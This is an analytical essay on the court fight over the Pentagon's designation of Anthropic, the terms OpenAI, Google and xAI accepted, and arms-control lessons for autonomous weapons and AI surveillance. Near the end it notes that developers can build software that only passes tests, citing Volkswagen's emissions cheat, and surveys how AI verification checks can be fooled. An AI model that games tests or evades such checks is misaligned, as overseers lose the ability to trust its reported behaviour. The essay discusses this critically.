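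Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which interpreted the 2018 law covering the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave these words their dictionary meanings, so "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, even with good intentions.

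Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon needs new versions, because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic trains each one. The majority also let Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic completely, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. It found that any fault in the late notice was harmless, since Anthropic later objected and lost.

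Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that its replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority is right that a supplier's motive makes no difference to a soldier whose software stops working. But almost every commercial AI model refuses some requests, and its maker retrains it for each new version. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary could therefore call almost any AI supplier a risk. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this does little to limit him if speed is enough to justify a clean break.

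Both courts can be right about the laws because the definitions differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their findings about Hegseth's motive are much harder to reconcile. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety rules for years without punishment, which suggests that Hegseth was responding to the refusal. But the government had also worked under the restrictions for two years, so the public quarrel may have mattered. Amodei announced the refusal on the day it became final, so the timing can't settle the question. Michael's memorandum cited both the restrictions and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

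On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and gives an American company less protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations get (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that what Congress said about the law also counts against the majority's dictionary reading.

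As of early December, the full court doesn't appear to have decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in military systems, although Lin's ruling allows other agencies to buy it.

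### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. But it said the contract prevented mass domestic surveillance, and prevented the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

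The weapons clause probably forbids little, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would protect the clause if Trump's rewrite weakens the directive. But the company has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't judge how firm that protection is.

OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. This preserves some of the monitoring that Anthropic had lost. OpenAI argued that running only in the cloud also rules out autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. A drone flying under jamming would need one, but a drone with a working link could send images to a model in the cloud and receive a target in return. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called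 OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks a few days earlier, with no publicly known exceptions. Google reportedly followed in April 2026 with a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. According to press reports, the text says that Google's AI isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is intended for is a good deal weaker than a prohibition.

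Some staff disagreed with their employers' decisions to sign. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In 2018 employees had persuaded Google to leave Maven, but this time neither company is known to have given up its agreement.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and the company's directors have no duty to the soldiers who depend on its software. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would have to know which program might refuse which order. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

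In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea so that its sea drones could attack Russian ships, and he refused because he feared escalation. Whether or not he was right, this left a businessman to decide whether an invaded country could carry out an attack. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's limits has to accept that another supplier may set limits they dislike.

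Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. In his view, declining to sell a product for a particular use is not the same as commanding an army. The government's case is strongest against a supplier that could interfere with software during an operation, and weaker against one that states its limits before the sale and can't alter the installed copy afterward.

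The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a use may be lawful only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. American agencies can buy location data without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to turn such data into a profile of one person's friends, religion and politics. Profiling a million people would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 analysts working for a year. Congress had little reason to forbid something so impractical. Software could do most of that work in days, without requiring a new law to permit it.

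Requiring that use be "lawful" restricts autonomous weapons even less, because the Pentagon mostly writes its own rules for them. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore largely accepts whatever the Pentagon decides to allow.

But this is a better argument for new laws than for leaving the matter to companies. Google could drop its pledges without asking anyone, and a person whom an agency had profiled in breach of Anthropic's terms would probably have no right to sue. Suppliers' limits are useful mainly as a public warning that legislation may be needed and as a stopgap while legislators decide.

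### When a refusing company can be replaced

Musk's refusal held because he controlled the network and Ukraine had no other satellite service that could do the job. Anthropic had neither advantage. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Replacing Claude still took some effort, and the Pentagon's technology chief gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it. A supplier's bargaining power depends roughly on the delay and expense of replacing it, which shrink as competing models become more alike.

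There is no clear evidence that the restrictions ever stopped the Pentagon from doing anything, because nobody has shown that it wanted to use Claude for either forbidden purpose in the two years they applied. They lasted until the Pentagon objected. Anthropic showed that a company could refuse, but it says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The next company to consider a refusal therefore has to plan for losing much more than one contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

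An army can also avoid suppliers' terms by downloading an open-weight model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of them into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else, since it couldn't recall the files. Days later, it allowed American national security agencies to use Llama. Some other open-weight models have licences that don't restrict military use.

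A rival state's weapons makers can use even a closed model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used Claude for attack-drone software, although it doesn't offer Claude in Russia. A supplier can close an account once it finds such work, but the developers keep the code. The work is also hard to spot, because a film crew's drone and an attack drone use much the same code to keep a camera on a moving lorry. A Pentagon official could fairly complain that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon, which had signed a contract, more effectively than developers who ignored the terms.

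## When restraint between rivals holds

A state can respond to a rival's forbidden drone by building the same drone, even though it can't sue. If the two expect to face each other for years, the threat of that response may stop either of them from starting. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both states race because neither can respond later to the other's choice. When the game repeats, restraint depends largely on how soon each would notice that the other had cheated.

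### How long cheating stays hidden

Suppose the two states play that game every year. A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets T = 5. Each state gets R = 3 if both hold back and P = 1 if both race. Each promises to hold back until it discovers that the other is cheating, and then to race forever. Both also discount payoffs by a factor d, between 0 and 1, for each year they have to wait. If d is 0.8, a point next year counts as 0.8 now, and a point the year after counts as 0.64.

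A state that keeps its promise gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T for the k years before its rival finds out and P in every later year, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ, which rearranges to:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so d has to be at least the k-th root of 0.5.

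| Years before the rival finds out (k) | Smallest d that makes restraint pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a d of 0.8 would keep its promise if cheating were detected within three years, but not if detection took four. Impatience lowers d, and so does an uncertain future. A president who may soon lose office has less reason to care about the later years, as does a government that expects to be fighting for survival by next summer. Patience has a drawback too, since a government that expects the terms to last for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones.

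How much a cheat gains matters as much as the delay. If cheating were worth only 3.5, a d of 0.67 would be enough to sustain restraint even with a four-year delay. But if a cheat's head start were so large that it still got 3 every year after its rival responded, no d below 1 would be enough. People who expect superintelligence to give one state a permanent lead are in effect saying that punishment would come too late to matter.

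The calculation also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. A government that mistook a reconnaissance drone for an autonomous weapon would end the agreement even though no one had broken it. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that since 1972, arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have included joint commissions to work through such doubts before either side retaliates.

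### A software update, and a camera at home

An army can update a drone's software so that it no longer waits for its operator's approval, and satellites can't detect the change. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a state could install the forbidden version after inspectors had left, far more easily than it could build extra missiles. Its rival might find out only in a war, and only if the wreckage still held a readable chip, so k is long. Worse, an army could comply for years with the update ready, then install it on the first day of fighting, when d is at its lowest.

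Norms against domestic surveillance face a different problem, because other states have little reason to punish violations. Hathaway (2002) explains in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that what a government does to its own citizens doesn't directly harm other states, so they gain little by policing it, and threatening to break the same rule in return is no deterrent. For example, if China scans every face in Xinjiang, the United States can't punish it by doing the same to Americans.

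In the terms of the formula, suppose a government values watching its people at 5 a year and leaving them alone at 3, whatever other governments do. T and P are then both 5. The "punishment" does the government no harm, and it does better by watching, however quickly others find out. Better inspection, the usual remedy in arms control, would therefore do little for surveillance norms on its own. Somebody with a reason to object, usually a court, a voter or a campaign group inside the country, has to be able to use what the inspectors find. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) describes growing evidence that human rights treaties work best in democracies and in countries with strong civil societies, and may fail where abuse is worst.

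Foreign pressure can restrain surveillance that reaches foreigners. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to American companies, largely because of American surveillance. Joe Biden responded in 2022 with an order that limited some of that surveillance and set up a court to review foreigners' complaints. The EU had a direct interest in Europeans' data and could bargain with access to its market, but no foreign government is in that position for the Uyghurs.

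### Lasers, gas, germs and landmines

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts since antiquity to control weapons, to see why a few succeeded. They count an attempt as a success only if it changed what states did. In their account, states want a ban when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. The ban then lasts if its terms are clear, armies can comply in practice, each side can tell whether the other is complying, and few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to make little or no difference.

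| Weapon | Military value | Ease of detection | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Injuries would reveal their use | Strong | The ban has held |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Use is often evident, but finding hidden stocks takes inspections | Very strong | Mostly held, with serious violations |
| Biological weapons | Low for most armies | Hard, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | Very strong | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
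| Anti-personnel landmines | Moderate, and higher for a country that fears invasion | Easy once people step on them, harder for stockpiles | Strong in most countries | Held widely until states bordering Russia left |

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the favourite precedent of campaigners against autonomous weapons, because states agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely. But states gave up very little, since their armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serve much the same purpose. If states banned autonomous drones that keep attacking after their link fails, they would have no similar legal substitute.

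Poison gas is better evidence that states will give up a useful weapon. Even the threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint partly to horror and partly to fear of reprisal. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who had no gas of their own. If fear of reprisal is the main reason for restraint, a rule on autonomous weapons might hold between the United States and China without protecting people whose side can't match the drones used against them.

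The Soviet germ programme is the worst case for relying on stigma. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it but still employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. At the payoffs used above, deterring a state that can hide its cheating for 14 years requires a d of 0.95. The stigma did give the Soviet government a reason to hide the programme. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, after judging that it could do without them, so it lost less from the Soviet deception than it would have with a more valuable weapon.

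The 1997 landmine treaty bans the production, storage and use of anti-personnel mines, and it had 166 parties before five states openly left. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland approved their exits, citing the growing military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). The three Baltic exits took effect in December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). Poland's took effect soon after. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

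Ukraine couldn't leave, because the treaty doesn't let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, and the other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

Russia never joined the treaty, so these countries weren't responding to a violation. They had given up mines without Russia doing the same, which carried little risk while they didn't expect an invasion but looked reckless after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the exits put civilians at risk for no good reason, and mines do go on killing long after a war. But a treaty that Russia doesn't join gives its neighbours no protection from Russian mines. If willing states write a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the first to leave may well be the ones that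 border it.

The wording of a rule also matters. Flat bans such as "no gas" have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Limits on how submarines could attack merchant ships collapsed in wartime because a submarine that surfaced to give warning was easy to sink. The two-tier approach that most states favour in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons contains both types of rule. Its second tier, which limits place, time and target, looks uncomfortably like the submarine rules. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would be clearer, though no easier to check.

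Negotiators can also guess wrong about a new technology. In 1899 they banned projectiles filled with gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise basing early bans on what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser ban does, and leaving out technical details that engineers will soon change.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

States could guard against cheating by allowing inspections, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another can respond by arming too or going to war. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state learns how to defeat the other. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two sides then pay for an arms race that both would rather have avoided.

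Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because he believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, not because he still had forbidden weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. Their most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

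AI worsens the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the army. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian technology, but they are widely used, and states have reached almost no agreements on such technologies. An inspector who examined a military's AI closely enough to find forbidden targeting software might also see its logistics, intelligence sources and blind spots.

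*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes from the same trade-off that arms control for AI in general is unlikely. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that commercial competition would keep driving AI forward even if armies stopped competing. Both arguments are convincing about AI as a whole but weaker against a rule on one use of it. In 1868, several governments agreed to give up exploding bullets, even though no nineteenth-century government could have abandoned industry as a whole.

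### How a norm spreads without police

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how some governments come to follow rules that nobody can enforce. First, a few committed people persuade some governments. One such person was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Once about a third of states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Votes for women took more than 80 years to reach 20 countries, then reached 48 more in 20 years. Support for the landmine ban passed 60 states in May 1997, and more than 120 signed it that December. In the last stage, people stop arguing about the norm.

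About two-thirds of the UN's members, 130 countries, have expressed support for binding rules on autonomous weapons. By the one-third threshold, a ban should be well under way, but saying that one wants a treaty is easier than giving up a weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For autonomous weapons, these states include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. The one-third threshold is a pattern that scholars observed in past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had a theory of why the tipping happens.

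A norm can influence a state that rejects it, but only if the state's leaders care what the norm's supporters think. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet by Abramson's account it made no new mines and used banned ones only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It had little need of them in those years, so the norm doesn't fully explain its restraint. In 2024 the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on American use.

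Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the injury follows directly from the act. A drone that kills a student at a petrol station fits that description much better than a risk score that leads to a police visit, then a detention, then a lost job. This is one more reason to expect surveillance norms to spread slowly.

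### The nuclear taboo and its critics

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence is the usual explanation, but Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* argues that such use has also become "practically unthinkable". Tannenwald's book (2007) examines four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, for example, some officials thought atomic bombs could halt China, which had none, but worry about public reactions at home and abroad helped hold Dwight Eisenhower back. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, lists leaders' own convictions as another restraint.

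Critics doubt that the taboo is very strong. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews survey experiments by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans about a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda. The respondents' views depended mostly on whether the weapon would work better than a conventional one. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment with questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect. Both sets of results are weak evidence about what a president would do, because the respondents had no responsibility for the decision. The archives Tannenwald used are better evidence.

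Goddard and Larkin distinguish people who oppose nuclear weapons as immoral in themselves from those who oppose them because they kill so many civilians. A small, accurate nuclear weapon would address much of the second objection but not the first. This distinction matters for AI because supporters of autonomous weapons already argue that machines can be more precise than soldiers. If they are right, a norm based on civilian deaths will weaken, but a norm that no machine should choose whom to kill wouldn't depend on accuracy.

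The nuclear taboo also grew out of revulsion at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were known worldwide. By contrast, the public first heard about the autonomous drones near Bakhmut two years after they had killed people.

### What a check on AI would show

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for software. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to convince a suspicious government.

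| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and data centres | How many chips a site has, and roughly how hard they are working | What a finished model is for, or what runs on a drone |
| Inspecting logs | Which targets software proposed, who approved them and how fast | Deleted or invented records, and strikes outside the logged system |
| Incident hotlines | The other side's explanation, within minutes | Whether the explanation is true |
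| Shared testing standards | How one version performs under agreed conditions | Whether the army fields that version |
| Watching behaviour | Whether an unmanned ship keeps its distance | What it will do after the next update |

Chips are the most promising thing to count, because the largest AI models need huge numbers of them in buildings that use a great deal of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international body to check what the chips are doing. It would look for clues from outside in electricity use, heat and network traffic. If it still couldn't be sure, it would have the chips switched off and send inspectors to confirm that they stayed off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre, modelled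 on nuclear treaties, as highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside could show whether anyone added or removed chips, though a mixture of old and new chips makes some of the other measurements harder to interpret.

This suits an agreement about superintelligence much better than one about weapons. The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial chip, and an army can train software to recognise a lorry without a giant data centre. Any AI agreement with verification would also be unusual. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since 1945, but only two major ones on other arms. One covers chemical weapons, and the other, which states have abandoned, covered conventional forces in Europe.

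Logs would show the most important facts about how a system like Lavender is used, such as how long officers looked at each name and how often they rejected one. An army could give the other side a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. An inspector could then ask for a particular day's records and check them against the code. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the records were complete or truthful to begin with, and opening them would expose informants and tactics. No army at war will open them to its enemy, but it might open them to its own parliament's investigators or a close ally.

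Hotlines and shared tests require less of governments because they don't limit any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz class them as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness. A general whose drone has strayed over a border can call to explain before the other side retaliates, but the other side can't tell from the call alone whether he is lying. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

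Common tests would let two armies mean the same thing by "reliable". But a developer can build software just to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. A state that published how its drones fail would also help its enemies fool them.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating what a rival can see instead of the software. States could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software steers them, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could check each warhead. Such a ban would be far easier to verify, but it would also take away the weapon Ukraine most depends on, so the countries with the greatest interest in drones would refuse.

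### Do agreements bind only the honest side?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI treaty would constrain only the United States, because American courts and companies would obey it and the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones didn't. They add that China trails in the best models and chips, so a slowdown would help it catch up. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that American negotiators are trying to protect.

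The Soviet germ programme and Germany's rearmament after Versailles strongly support this view. Germany's neighbours could see it rearming and did little about it. A government can detect cheating and still be unwilling to respond, but the formula above assumes it is willing.

But Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools, though they admit that smugglers and cloud services weaken those controls. If the United States can trace chips well enough to enforce an embargo, it can trace some of them well enough to verify a treaty. An embargo does have the advantage of not needing China's consent.

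Egel and Vaynman reply that arms control has always depended on each side believing that the other also gains, not on trust. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and also broke the SALT II limits on missiles, but neither agreement collapsed as a result. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, two years before Moscow settled the earlier violations. Other governments didn't rush to copy Assad's use of gas. The two sides also needn't want the same thing from a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the missile-defence treaty lasted partly because its American supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at once.

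These agreements eventually ended, but a rule that holds for 30 years is still valuable. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

A rule between states that distrust each other holds best when each would want to follow it even if the other didn't, or when each would immediately see the other break it. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons meets the first condition, since no president gains from a launch nobody ordered. A ban on drones that choose human targets meets neither, because the drones are valuable weapons and a rival couldn't detect a breach until one killed someone.

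A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good example of the latter. Their warships kept nearly colliding, so the two governments agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, with a yearly meeting of naval officers to go over complaints. The agreement lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the rest of the Cold War. A captain could see a violation from the bridge, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. The United States and China could write similar rules for unmanned ships without showing each other any code.
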